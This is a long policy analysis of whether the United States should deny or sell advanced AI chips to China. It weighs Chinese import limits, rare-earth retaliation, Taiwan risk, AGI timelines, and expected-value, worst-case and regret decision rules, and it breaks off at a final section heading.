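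AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 but had no plans to ship more. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, didn't explain why. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Together they have about a quarter more computing power than all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

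China's limits on chip imports are strong evidence against the idea that foreign sales now slow its self-sufficiency. Suppose that Chinese companies want 100 chips and Chinese factories can supply 40. A government that wants both compute and a domestic industry will let in at most 60 foreign chips, and fewer each year as its own factories grow. Imports then give Chinese developers more compute without taking customers from Huawei. Beijing has been stricter, keeping out chips that its own companies wanted and Huawei couldn't replace.

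Supporters of diffusion can reply that Beijing became so wary because Washington kept changing the rules. If the United States had never restricted chips, Chinese companies might still be buying Nvidia's and ignoring Huawei's. That argument is plausible and supports the view that denial sped up China's efforts. But it doesn't show that sales would work now, since Chinese officials have no reason to believe that an American promise of supply would outlast the next dispute or president.

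They could also point out that an offer to sell does little harm while Beijing limits imports, which has been true of the H200 so far. But Beijing can lift its limits at any time. It can protect its chipmakers while AGI seems far away and buy heavily once AGI seems close, when the chips would help it most. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could be in mainland data centres within months.

### Minerals

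China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets and lasers. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to China. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

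The rare-earth restrictions had more effect. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Within weeks, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a plant in Chicago for a week. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July, Lutnick linked the decision to the negotiations over rare earths. Chinese retaliation had helped reverse a chip restriction after three months, before the restriction could have had much effect on Chinese models.

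The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. The United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and in October China announced much broader controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that these added five more rare earths and applied to foreign products made with Chinese material, much as American chip controls apply to goods made in Taiwan. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, both sides suspended their new rules for a year, but the April licence requirements stayed in force.

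China has also used export controls in disputes about other things, so chip denial isn't responsible for all of this retaliation. In June 2026 China restricted exports to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) describes this as an answer to a Pentagon blacklist. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) lists new controls on drones and their components in August, among other measures. Even if the United States sold China every chip it wanted, the two countries would still have disputes, and China could still restrict mineral exports in response.

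China's mineral restrictions also encourage its customers to become self-sufficient, just as American chip restrictions encourage China. Japan is the best precedent. After China interrupted rare-earth shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in mines elsewhere, stockpiled material and learned to use less of it. Its dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. Denial can therefore push a determined government towards self-sufficiency and still leave it vulnerable many years later. Advanced chips are much harder to make than rare earths are to refine, but China is also spending far more than Japan did.

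### The reaction to the November 2026 rule

China's response to the American rule of November 16 on remote access and sales to five other countries was mostly verbal in the first weeks. The foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), accused the United States of coercion and of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

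Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. On November 24, China extended a concession by announcing that it would keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports suspended until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users remained.

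China stayed calm even though the rule did some harm. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. China probably stayed calm because it wants a lasting trade agreement and is keeping its options open. Its earlier suspensions lasted a year, and the new ones last two months. The pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls, which China had extended a week before the American rule, ends even sooner, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China can therefore retaliate on January 10 by letting that pause expire.

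### Taiwan

People often associate Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, with the argument that chip denial makes a war over Taiwan more likely. TSMC's factories would probably not survive an invasion in working order, so invading would damage China's own economy as long as China relies on them. If the United States cuts China off from Taiwanese chips and China learns to do without them, China loses that reason for restraint, while the United States still depends on Taiwan. Chinese leaders might then calculate that a war would hurt the United States more than China.

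There are good reasons to doubt that chip controls make China more likely to attack Taiwan. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and Chinese companies still buy many others from TSMC, accounting for about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Chips are also a small part of what a war would cost China. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year, mostly because of lost trade, sanctions and missing chips. Chinese leaders care about Taiwan for political reasons that long predate the chip industry. And Beijing wants to end its dependence on Taiwanese chips whatever Washington does, so selling it advanced chips could only postpone the end of that dependence.

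These replies reduce the worry but don't remove it, because a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, according to the same study. If denial raised the probability of war by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $100 billion, about five years of Chinese revenue at the $20 billion a year considered earlier. Nobody knows whether the true effect is one point, a hundredth of a point or nothing.

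If timelines are short, Chinese leaders might become desperate enough to see Taiwan's chip factories as a target, especially if they believed that the United States was about to build AGI on Taiwanese chips that China couldn't buy. An attack wouldn't remove the chips already in American data centres, so it would do little to stop an AGI that was only months away. It could do more to stop one expected in three or four years, because most of the chips needed to build it wouldn't have been made yet.

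### Which responses depend on AGI's date

| Chinese response | Policy that prompts it | Time to take effect | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding minerals | Denial | Weeks | Whenever AGI arrives |
| More efficient use of chips | Denial | Months | Whenever AGI arrives |
| Limiting imports of American chips | Diffusion | Weeks | Whenever AGI arrives |
| Faster self-sufficiency | Denial | Several years | A little from 2030, mostly after 2035 |
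| Exporting Chinese AI chips in volume | Denial | 2030s | Mostly if AGI arrives after 2035 |
| Less economic reason to avoid war over Taiwan | Denial | As self-sufficiency approaches | Mostly if AGI arrives after 2035 |
| Attacking Taiwan to stop American AGI | Denial | Immediate | If China expects AGI within a few years |

Chip exports are in the late group because Huawei is short of chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Huawei's interest in markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but each chip it sends there is one fewer for a Chinese developer. The November rule may help Huawei sell in Malaysia by making American chips harder to get.

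China will act on its own leaders' expectations about AGI, which may be very different from those of forecasters in California. A government that expected AGI in 2028 would have little reason to leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to protect chipmakers whose factories will matter most in the 2030s. Beijing's import limits suggest that it expects AGI later or doubts that AGI will be decisive, though it could also be holding out for better chips. If Chinese leaders came to expect AGI that soon, they would probably buy whatever chips Washington let them have, and they would have much more reason to use their mineral exports as leverage to get them.

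## How likely must early AGI be for denial to be the better bet?

With the illustrative payoffs below, denial is the better bet if AGI has at least a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. Only short and medium timelines meet that condition. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and people who agree about timelines can disagree about those.

The usual way to compare bets is by expected value. A policy's expected value is the sum of its payoffs in each scenario, each multiplied by the probability of that scenario. A policy that yields 10 with a probability of 30% and −2 with a probability of 70% has an expected value of 3 − 1.4 = 1.6.

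### An illustrative payoff table

| | Early AGI (by end of 2029) | Middle AGI (2030–2035) | Late AGI (after 2035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 6 | 8 | −4 |
| Diffusion, including sales to China | −6 | −2 | 5 |
| Denial's advantage | 12 | 10 | −9 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and their units are arbitrary. A positive number means the policy leaves the United States better off on balance, counting security, prosperity, influence and the risk of an AI disaster.

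Denial yields less in the early window than in the middle one because denying China chips takes one to two years to affect its models. In the earlier calculation, denial removes an average of 30–34% of the compute behind Chinese models over the years in the early window and 27–49% over those in the middle window. The higher figures assume that China becomes self-sufficient at the end of 2039. If 2035 is more realistic, the value of 8 is too high.

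Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 support the positive sign for the middle window. With strict enforcement, the United States has 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times as much if it grows quickly. With a more transactional policy, which lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies, the ratios are 5 and 3. If American compute is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 70% less compute than the transactional policy does if chip production grows slowly, and 40% less if it grows quickly.

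Chinese executives also describe an early effect. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi of Tencent, who said in 2025 that computing resources were the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

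Denial has negative value in the late window because by then Chinese factories can replace most of the missing chips, American companies have lost years of revenue, and Chinese chipmaking has probably sped up a little. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the November rule to follow a similar pattern, reducing China's access to chips in the short term and giving it more incentive to make its own.

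By contrast, diffusion gives Chinese developers more compute within a year or two, while its benefits, lock-in and influence over standards, take five years or more to build. The 5 for late AGI reflects the hope that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Since Beijing has let in so few American chips, this 5 is probably generous too.

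### The break-even point

Let q be the probability that AGI is late, and split the rest equally, so that the early and middle windows each get (1 − q)/2. The expected values are

Denial: (6 + 8)(1 − q)/2 − 4q = 7 − 11q

Diffusion: (−6 − 2)(1 − q)/2 + 5q = −4 + 9q

These are equal when 20q = 11, or q = 0.55. Diffusion wins above that and denial wins below it.

Splitting the remaining probability equally between the early and middle windows has little effect on the threshold, which would be 0.57 if all of it went to the early window and 0.53 if all of it went to the middle window. Someone who saw no chance of AGI before 2030 could therefore still prefer denial.

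Only the bottom row of the table affects the choice. If denial's average advantage in the first two windows is A, and diffusion's advantage in the late window is B, the threshold is

A / (A + B),

which here is 11/20.

In the three distributions derived earlier from published forecasts, q is 0.10, 0.40 and 0.75. Using each distribution's actual split, denial beats diffusion 5.4 to −4.1 on short timelines and 2.7 to −0.2 on medium ones, while diffusion wins 2.9 to −1.2 on long ones. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant from January 2027, the break-even point corresponds to a median arrival date of about 2037.

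Forecasters on Metaculus have moved further from that date since early 2026. By the middle of the year, their median for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of their distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That implies a probability of a little over a quarter that AGI arrives after 2035, about half of what would make diffusion the better bet. Even if the platform's tests for AGI are too easy, correcting for that would have to shift the forecast a lot to favor diffusion.

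### Changing the payoffs

The last three columns of this table show denial's expected value minus diffusion's, so a negative number means that diffusion wins.

| Change to the payoffs | Threshold for q | Break-even median | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 2037 | 9.5 | 2.9 | −4.1 |
| Early and middle payoffs doubled | 0.71 | 2045 | 19.9 | 9.4 | −1.4 |
| Early payoffs set to zero | 0.36 | 2033 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −5.3 |
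| Denial's early and middle advantage halved | 0.38 | 2033 | 4.3 | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| Diffusion's late advantage cut from 9 to 3 | 0.79 | 2052 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

If controls come too late to affect early AGI, the early column becomes zero. Denial and diffusion then almost tie under medium timelines. Short timelines still favour denial, but only slightly, because the choice now depends entirely on the 30% chance that AGI arrives after 2029.

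An estimate of zero is too pessimistic. The critic who made the too-late argument conceded this for chip controls in an addendum to *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. The argument also leaves out rented chips, which American companies can switch off immediately. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, which ends unregulated renting and smuggling as well as H200 sales, the American compute advantage grows from 6 times to 12 times during 2027.

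Halving denial's advantage models heavy leakage. This is a realistic case, since Nanos and colleagues trace 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips to China, and it makes diffusion the better bet under medium timelines. Halving slightly understates the case for denial, though, because leaked chips also earn money for Nvidia and weaken China's motive to replace them, which would reduce denial's later drawbacks.

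Long timelines favour diffusion only if chip sales achieve a lot by the late 2030s. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology official, doubts they will. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he describes China's usual approach as "buy it until you can make it", after which it shuts out the American supplier and competes for the world market. He sees almost no chance of preventing this in AI chips, so he focuses on what happens in the meantime. If he is right, diffusion's late advantage might be 3 rather than 9, and denial would be slightly better even on long timelines.

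For people with medium timelines, the middle window matters most. If it had the late window's payoffs, as Brookings in effect assumes, medium timelines would favour diffusion by 3.8 points rather than denial by 2.9. With the other columns unchanged, denial needs an advantage of only about two points in the middle window to be the better bet.

### Do the larger stakes of early AGI settle the matter?

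Some supporters of denial would say these payoffs are far too even. If AGI comes soon, a short lead might become permanent, whereas a government that denied chips unnecessarily would lose only some trade and influence. *America's plan to control global AI*, on the blog Programmable Mutter, quotes an anonymous US official who thought American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and so "every minute counts". The post also points out that the bet could go wrong if AGI does not arrive by 2027.

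Suppose that we multiply the early and middle payoffs by k. The threshold becomes

11k / (11k + 9).

It is 0.71 when k is 2, 0.92 when k is 10 and 0.99 when k is 100. In the last case, a 1% chance of AGI by 2035 is enough to justify denial.

Sarma and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a catastrophe it might prevent. They also warn that the harm from too much caution is easy to underrate, because a disaster is vivid and people know whom to blame, but nobody can count the inventions a restriction prevented.

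The argument for preparing for AGI despite uncertain timelines works better for preparation in general than for chip denial. If the government trains people to evaluate AI systems and AGI arrives in 2050, those people will still have been useful. Denial has no similar benefit if AGI arrives late. Nvidia can't recover the Chinese sales it lost, and the Chinese companies that learned to use Huawei's chips will still know how to use them.

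High stakes favour denial only if they are higher for early AGI than for late AGI. AGI in 2040 could be as powerful as AGI in 2028, and doubling every payoff leaves the threshold at 0.55. Early AGI may well deserve more weight, since governments would have less time to adapt and American chips would still be hard for China to replace. That could justify doubling the early and middle payoffs, but multiplying them by 100 would need a much stronger argument.

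A better way to account for a possible catastrophe is to estimate how much denial changes its probability. Suppose China getting AGI first would be 1,000 points worse for the United States. Denial's 12-point advantage if AGI arrives early is then equivalent to reducing the chance of that outcome by 1.2 percentage points. Anyone who assigns denial a much larger advantage has to explain why chip policy would reduce the chance by much more. They also have to be confident that denial reduces the total risk of disaster, because if it makes a reckless race more likely, large stakes count against denial.

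### Why people with the same timeline disagree

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman sort possible futures into eight worlds using three questions, none of which is about dates: whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate and sell what others invent.

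Sullivan and Feldman want the tightest enforceable controls if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. If copying is easy because China has good chips of its own, they think chip controls become essentially useless, even if superintelligence is possible. If copying is easy because of theft or distillation, they think controls still buy some time. They also think controls remain valuable without superintelligence if China is racing and copying is hard. Two people who expect AGI in 2030 could therefore disagree about denial because one thinks Chinese laboratories can copy whatever American ones do. If denial's average advantage is 11 points when copying is hard and 2 when it is easy, someone who thinks both equally likely should favor denial only if they put the probability of early AGI above 0.42.

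People who agree on the timeline and every payoff may still choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose two officials accept the original table and put q at 0.6. The first maximises expected value and chooses diffusion, by 1.4 to 0.4. The second especially fears the worst outcome, diffusion's −6 if AGI is early, and gives it triple weight. This lowers diffusion's value to −1, so the second chooses denial. Ordinary caution doesn't have this effect. If an official counts every loss double, including denial's, the threshold is 0.54, almost the same as before.

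The deepest disagreement is about whether an American lead is good. Anthropic thinks democracies have to lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance when industry, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. Someone persuaded by this would put smaller numbers in the early column, however soon they expected AGI.

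A lead could also be valuable because it gives the leader time to be careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow AI progress down, because an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. As Rhodium Group describes this view, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too, and chip controls are a way to make that happen. But a nine-month lead, which is at the upper end of current estimates, is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from denial slowing China further or from an agreement with Beijing.

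Some opponents of controls think denial makes such an agreement less likely, because China would resent the controls and be reluctant to accept permanent inferiority. If the controls worked, the United States would also have a larger lead to give up in any equal deal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. One precedent is weak evidence, and a country that is far behind might also welcome a pause. But for someone who thinks only a joint pause can make AGI safe, short timelines are a reason to sell chips. If denial were 12 points worse than diffusion in the early window instead of 12 points better, diffusion would come out 7.3 points ahead under the short distribution.

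### Do short timelines imply denial?

Short timelines justify denial only if at least three further premises hold: controls can take effect before AGI arrives, leaks and copying don't cancel most of the effect, and slowing China makes the United States safer. The first is quite secure if AGI arrives in 2029 or later, but doubtful for controls on new chip sales if it arrives in 2027. The second is plausible and depends on enforcement. The third is the most disputed, and a better forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't resolve it.

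Someone who accepts all three and thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2035 should prefer denial to diffusion, unless they expect diffusion to have unusually large benefits after that. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could still oppose selling chips to China because they think it will buy American ones only until its own are good enough.

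## Which policy holds up if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

With the illustrative payoffs used above, denial is a safer choice than diffusion if the probability of each window is unknown. Its worst outcome is less bad, and when it is the wrong choice, it falls short of the better policy by less. But this result depends on the payoff to the United States from denial if AGI comes late. If that payoff were −8 instead of −4, diffusion would do better on both measures.

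The probabilities are hard to trust because the three distributions derived earlier give a chance of AGI after 2035 that ranges from 10% to 75%. The break-even point of 55% falls between those figures, so an official can't use expected value to choose between the policies unless they can narrow the range.

### Deep uncertainty and robust decision making

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them. Chip policy involves all three. Analysts disagree about how much a shortage of chips holds back Chinese AI, when AGI will arrive, and whether an American lead would make anyone safer.

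Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases where the probabilities cannot be trusted. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper et al., 2013) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts first estimate what will happen and then recommend the best policy given that estimate. Maximising expected value works the same way. Both start with probabilities, so people who disagree about them end up arguing about forecasts rather than policies.

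Robust decision making starts from a proposed policy rather than from probabilities. Analysts run the policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, identify the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less often. The goal is a policy that performs well across a wide range of plausible futures, even if another policy might do better in any one of them. Analysts use probabilities late, if at all, when officials ask how likely the failure conditions would have to be to justify choosing a different policy.

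RAND used the method in 2007 to test the long-range plan of a water agency in Southern California. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Costs were high only when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. When the analysts added a review every five years, with corrective action if a shortage was developing, the number of failures fell to about 30.

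The method can also expose an unexamined assumption. When Congress was debating in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. But they assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation.

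These are RAND's own accounts of its successes. Chip policy is harder than water planning in that China will respond to whatever the United States does, whereas a water plan doesn't affect rainfall.

The variations on the payoff table in the previous section allow a very small exercise of the same kind. Five sets of payoffs and three timelines give 15 cases, and denial has the higher expected value in nine. Diffusion has the higher value in the other six, but in two of those its margin is less than half a point. The remaining four all combine long timelines with a large benefit from diffusion after 2035. Denial therefore resembles the water plan, because it does clearly worse only when two conditions coincide. The count of nine to six means little in itself, since none of the 15 cases makes denial more harmful in the late window or treats an American lead as bad, and adding such cases would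 help diffusion.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for the governance of advanced AI, and warns that policies based on contested forecasts lead to either gridlock or overconfidence. Brookings' support for H200 sales was overconfident because it rested partly on a judgement that AI progress had hit a wall. Forecasts that move by years within a few months can also make officials stop listening. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions in such conditions often undermines both trust and decisions.

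### Worst cases and regrets

The payoff table has only three scenarios and two policies, so we can apply simple decision rules by hand. Decision theorists first discard any dominated option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus on this step but no agreement on how to choose among the remaining options. Here the step eliminates neither policy, because denial is better in the early and middle windows and diffusion is better in the late one.

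A cautious official could pick the policy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. Denial's lowest payoff is −4 and diffusion's is −6, so an official following this rule would choose denial.

Another common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a scenario is how far its payoff falls short of the best policy's. If AGI arrives late, for example, diffusion yields 5 and denial yields −4, so denial's regret is 9.

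| Policy | Regret if AGI is early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −4 |
| Diffusion | 12 | 10 | 0 | 12 | −6 |
| Denial, if its late payoff is −8 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | −8 |

This rule also favours denial, whose largest regret is 9, compared with 12 for diffusion. But if denial's late payoff is −8, its worst payoff falls below diffusion's and its largest regret rises above diffusion's, so both rules favour diffusion.

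A payoff of −8 is plausible. It could represent a world in which denial noticeably raised the risk of a war over Taiwan or helped create a Chinese chip industry that took most of the foreign market from American companies. The worst-case ranking flips when the payoff drops below −6 and the regret ranking when it drops below −7, so between those values the two rules favor different policies. Nobody can estimate a chip policy's effects after 2035 that precisely. An official who adopts either rule no longer needs a forecast of AGI but still needs a good estimate of how much harm denial would do if AGI came late.

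Both rules also have defects. The worst-case rule depends only on the worst case, so it would still favour denial if diffusion yielded 500 in the late window rather than 5. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models of climate and the economy, calls decisions made this way "often too conservative". Minimax regret handles this example better, because denial's largest regret would rise to 504.

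But under the regret rule, the ranking of two policies can change when a third is added, even one that hardly anyone would choose. Suppose the United States could also sell China unlimited chipmaking equipment, with a payoff of 10 if AGI were late and −20 otherwise. Denial's late regret would rise from 9 to 14, because the best late payoff would now be 10. Diffusion's largest regret would still be 12, so diffusion would now rank above denial. The availability of a reckless policy seems a poor reason to find chip sales more attractive.

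We could instead give every scenario equal weight, but the result would then depend on how we divide up the future. On the original table, denial beats diffusion by 3.3 to −1. If we split the late window into three periods with the same payoffs and weight all five periods equally, diffusion wins by 1.4 to 0.4. The worst-case and regret rules don't have this problem, since splitting a window doesn't change its payoffs.

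*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains why rules for choosing a policy without reliable probabilities give different answers. The rules differ in whether they use payoffs or regrets, whether they use one extreme scenario, several or all of them, and how they combine results across scenarios. McPhail and colleagues think the choice of rule should depend on the decision and on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. An official's preference for the worst-case rule therefore reflects an attitude to risk, and other officials who accept the same facts can reasonably object.

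RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) sensibly urges national security leaders to be ready for major events this decade, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. A government can prepare for early AGI without adopting the worst-case rule and basing every policy on that possibility.

### If only a range of forecasts is credible

Throwing out all the probabilities is an overreaction. An official may not know whether the chance of late AGI is 10% or 75%, but can still doubt that it is 0% or 100%. The worst-case and regret rules do not weight windows by probability, so even a very improbable window can determine the choice of policy.

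A compromise is to calculate expected values under each credible distribution, then compare regrets across distributions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does something similar for climate policy. It uses expected values for the uncertain numbers within each of 100 models, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models.

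In the previous section's results, denial yields 4.1 points less expected value than diffusion if the long distribution is right, while diffusion yields 9.5 points less than denial if the short one is right. Denial is the safer choice, even with a late payoff of −8, where the two gaps are 7.1 and 9.1 points. Diffusion becomes safer only if that payoff falls to about −10. The flip in the table is therefore less worrying for someone who accepts that AGI has some chance of arriving by 2035.

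This result depends on including the short distribution. With only the medium and long ones, diffusion's largest loss is 2.9, compared with denial's 4.1, so diffusion becomes the safer choice even with the original payoffs. Denial is robust mainly because it protects against short timelines. Ruling those out after the evidence of autumn 2026 would require a lot of confidence, but someone that confident should not find the robustness argument for denial convincing.

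### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan and Feldman describe what the United States should do in each of the eight worlds that they derive from their three questions. They don't assign payoffs or probabilities to these worlds. In the four worlds without superintelligence, AI is "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stops at some limit, at least for a while, and systems that excel at mathematics or coding may still struggle with judgement or physical work.

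| World | Type of AI | Catching up | Is China racing? | Export controls | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Tighten as far as the US can enforce | Silent |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Silent, but protect compute, model weights and talent | Selective, for allies and partners |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has its own good chips; otherwise they buy time | The main contest if China has its own good chips; otherwise silent |
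| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Silent | Spread American systems before China fills the gap |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Still valuable, but must not hinder deployment abroad | Spread American and allied systems quickly |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | No | Silent, but keep critical elements at home | Welcome partners, putting safety before speed |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful | A core part of foreign policy |
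| 8 | Bounded | Easy | No | Silent | Make American and allied systems the default |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls in all four worlds where China is racing and in none where it isn't. They may think controls matter less when China isn't trying to reach the frontier, or they may expect existing controls to continue. We don't know which, so we can't count the worlds where they don't discuss controls for or against denial.

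The essay's advice on diffusion is more consistent. It recommends spreading American systems to allies and other countries in seven of the eight worlds, though in World 3 only if China has good chips of its own. It does not recommend selling advanced chips to China in any world, and in World 5 it recommends controls on China alongside rapid diffusion elsewhere. The essay therefore gives much more support to selling in third countries than to the pure diffusion policy in the payoff table, which includes sales to China.

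The case for controls in the table also depends on both what AI becomes and how easily China can catch up. Controls stay valuable in World 5, where AI is bounded, but not in World 3 if China has good chips of its own. Starting from World 1, a change that makes it easier for China to catch up therefore weakens the case for denial more than a change to bounded AI does.

This is a problem for the Brookings argument that the United States should loosen controls if superintelligence isn't imminent. For Sullivan and Feldman, a plateau could justify chip sales only if China can also copy American advances easily, and perhaps not even then. In World 7, where both conditions hold and China is racing, they say only that controls offer less benefit and might in some extreme cases undermine American diffusion.

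Sullivan was national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the government introduced the chip controls, so he has some reason to find worlds in which they work. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and he and Feldman also describe worlds in which controls do little, which is more than many supporters of denial concede.

### Weaknesses of the framework

Each question in Sullivan and Feldman's framework has only two answers, and the current evidence doesn't clearly fit either. The best Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, which suggests catching up is easy, but China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and can't make enough good chips, which suggests it is hard. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that rivals may copy a model much more easily than the hardware behind it. Their framework would be more useful for chip policy if it asked about models and hardware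 separately, because chip controls restrict hardware.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. Its developers want more American chips, but its government has kept hundreds of thousands of those chips waiting in Hong Kong to protect domestic chipmakers. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge such middle positions and suggest treating each answer as a matter of probability.

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 350 people for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), asking who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. About 46% expected only two or three actors, and 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale. This is good evidence that experts disagree deeply, but weak evidence that the future will match either extreme. The Council suggests that respondents may also have meant different things by diffusion.

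The worlds also have no dates, which is a more serious omission for anyone thinking about timelines. World 1 in 2028 would be very different from World 1 in 2045, when China might have all the chips it needs and catching up might no longer be hard. AGI doesn't have an obvious place in the framework either. An AI could do most economically valuable work without improving itself into a superintelligence, and it would count as bounded even if it transformed the economy. Someone could therefore expect AGI by 2030 and still think we are in World 5.

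Sullivan and Feldman also leave the probabilities to the reader. They want policymakers to choose the world they consider most likely, hedge against the most dangerous ones, and revise the odds as intelligence agencies collect evidence. This is more practical than treating all eight worlds as equally likely, but it relies on the forecasts that robust decision making is meant to postpone.

The odds are hard to estimate because the answers to the three questions influence one another. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of being achievable, and catching up is equally likely to be hard or easy in either case. Suppose also that China has an 80% chance of racing if superintelligence is achievable and a 20% chance if it isn't, which makes its overall chance of racing 50%. Treating the three questions as independent would give World 1 a probability of 12.5%, but the correct figure is 20%.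 Underestimating World 1 is a serious mistake because the stakes are highest there. Worlds 2 and 4 may also be short-lived. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

American policy also affects which world arises, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. Suppose that export controls are worth 10 if catching up stays hard and nothing if it becomes easy, while having no controls is worth 4 if it stays hard and 2 if it becomes easy. If catching up has a 50% chance of staying hard under either policy, controls are better, by 5 to 3. But if controls push China into building its own chips and cut that chance to 20%, their value falls to 2, below the 3 for having no controls. An analyst who compared the policies only within each world would miss this effect.

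The regret table has the same limitation, because it assumes AGI would arrive in the same window under denial and diffusion. It therefore leaves out a possible benefit of denial: American companies might feel less pressure from China and slow down, so AGI might arrive later and more safely. It also leaves out the possible harm if China responded to denial by racing harder.

A drop from 50% to 20% is probably too large for the next several years. As discussed earlier, denial has plausibly sped up Chinese chipmaking by a year or two, and China's factories face bottlenecks that extra demand can't remove. The effect would matter more in the late 2030s. It also comes mainly from denying China chips rather than the machines that make them, so a government worried about helping China catch up has more reason to relax controls on chips than on chipmaking equipment.

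## How easily can each policy be reversed?

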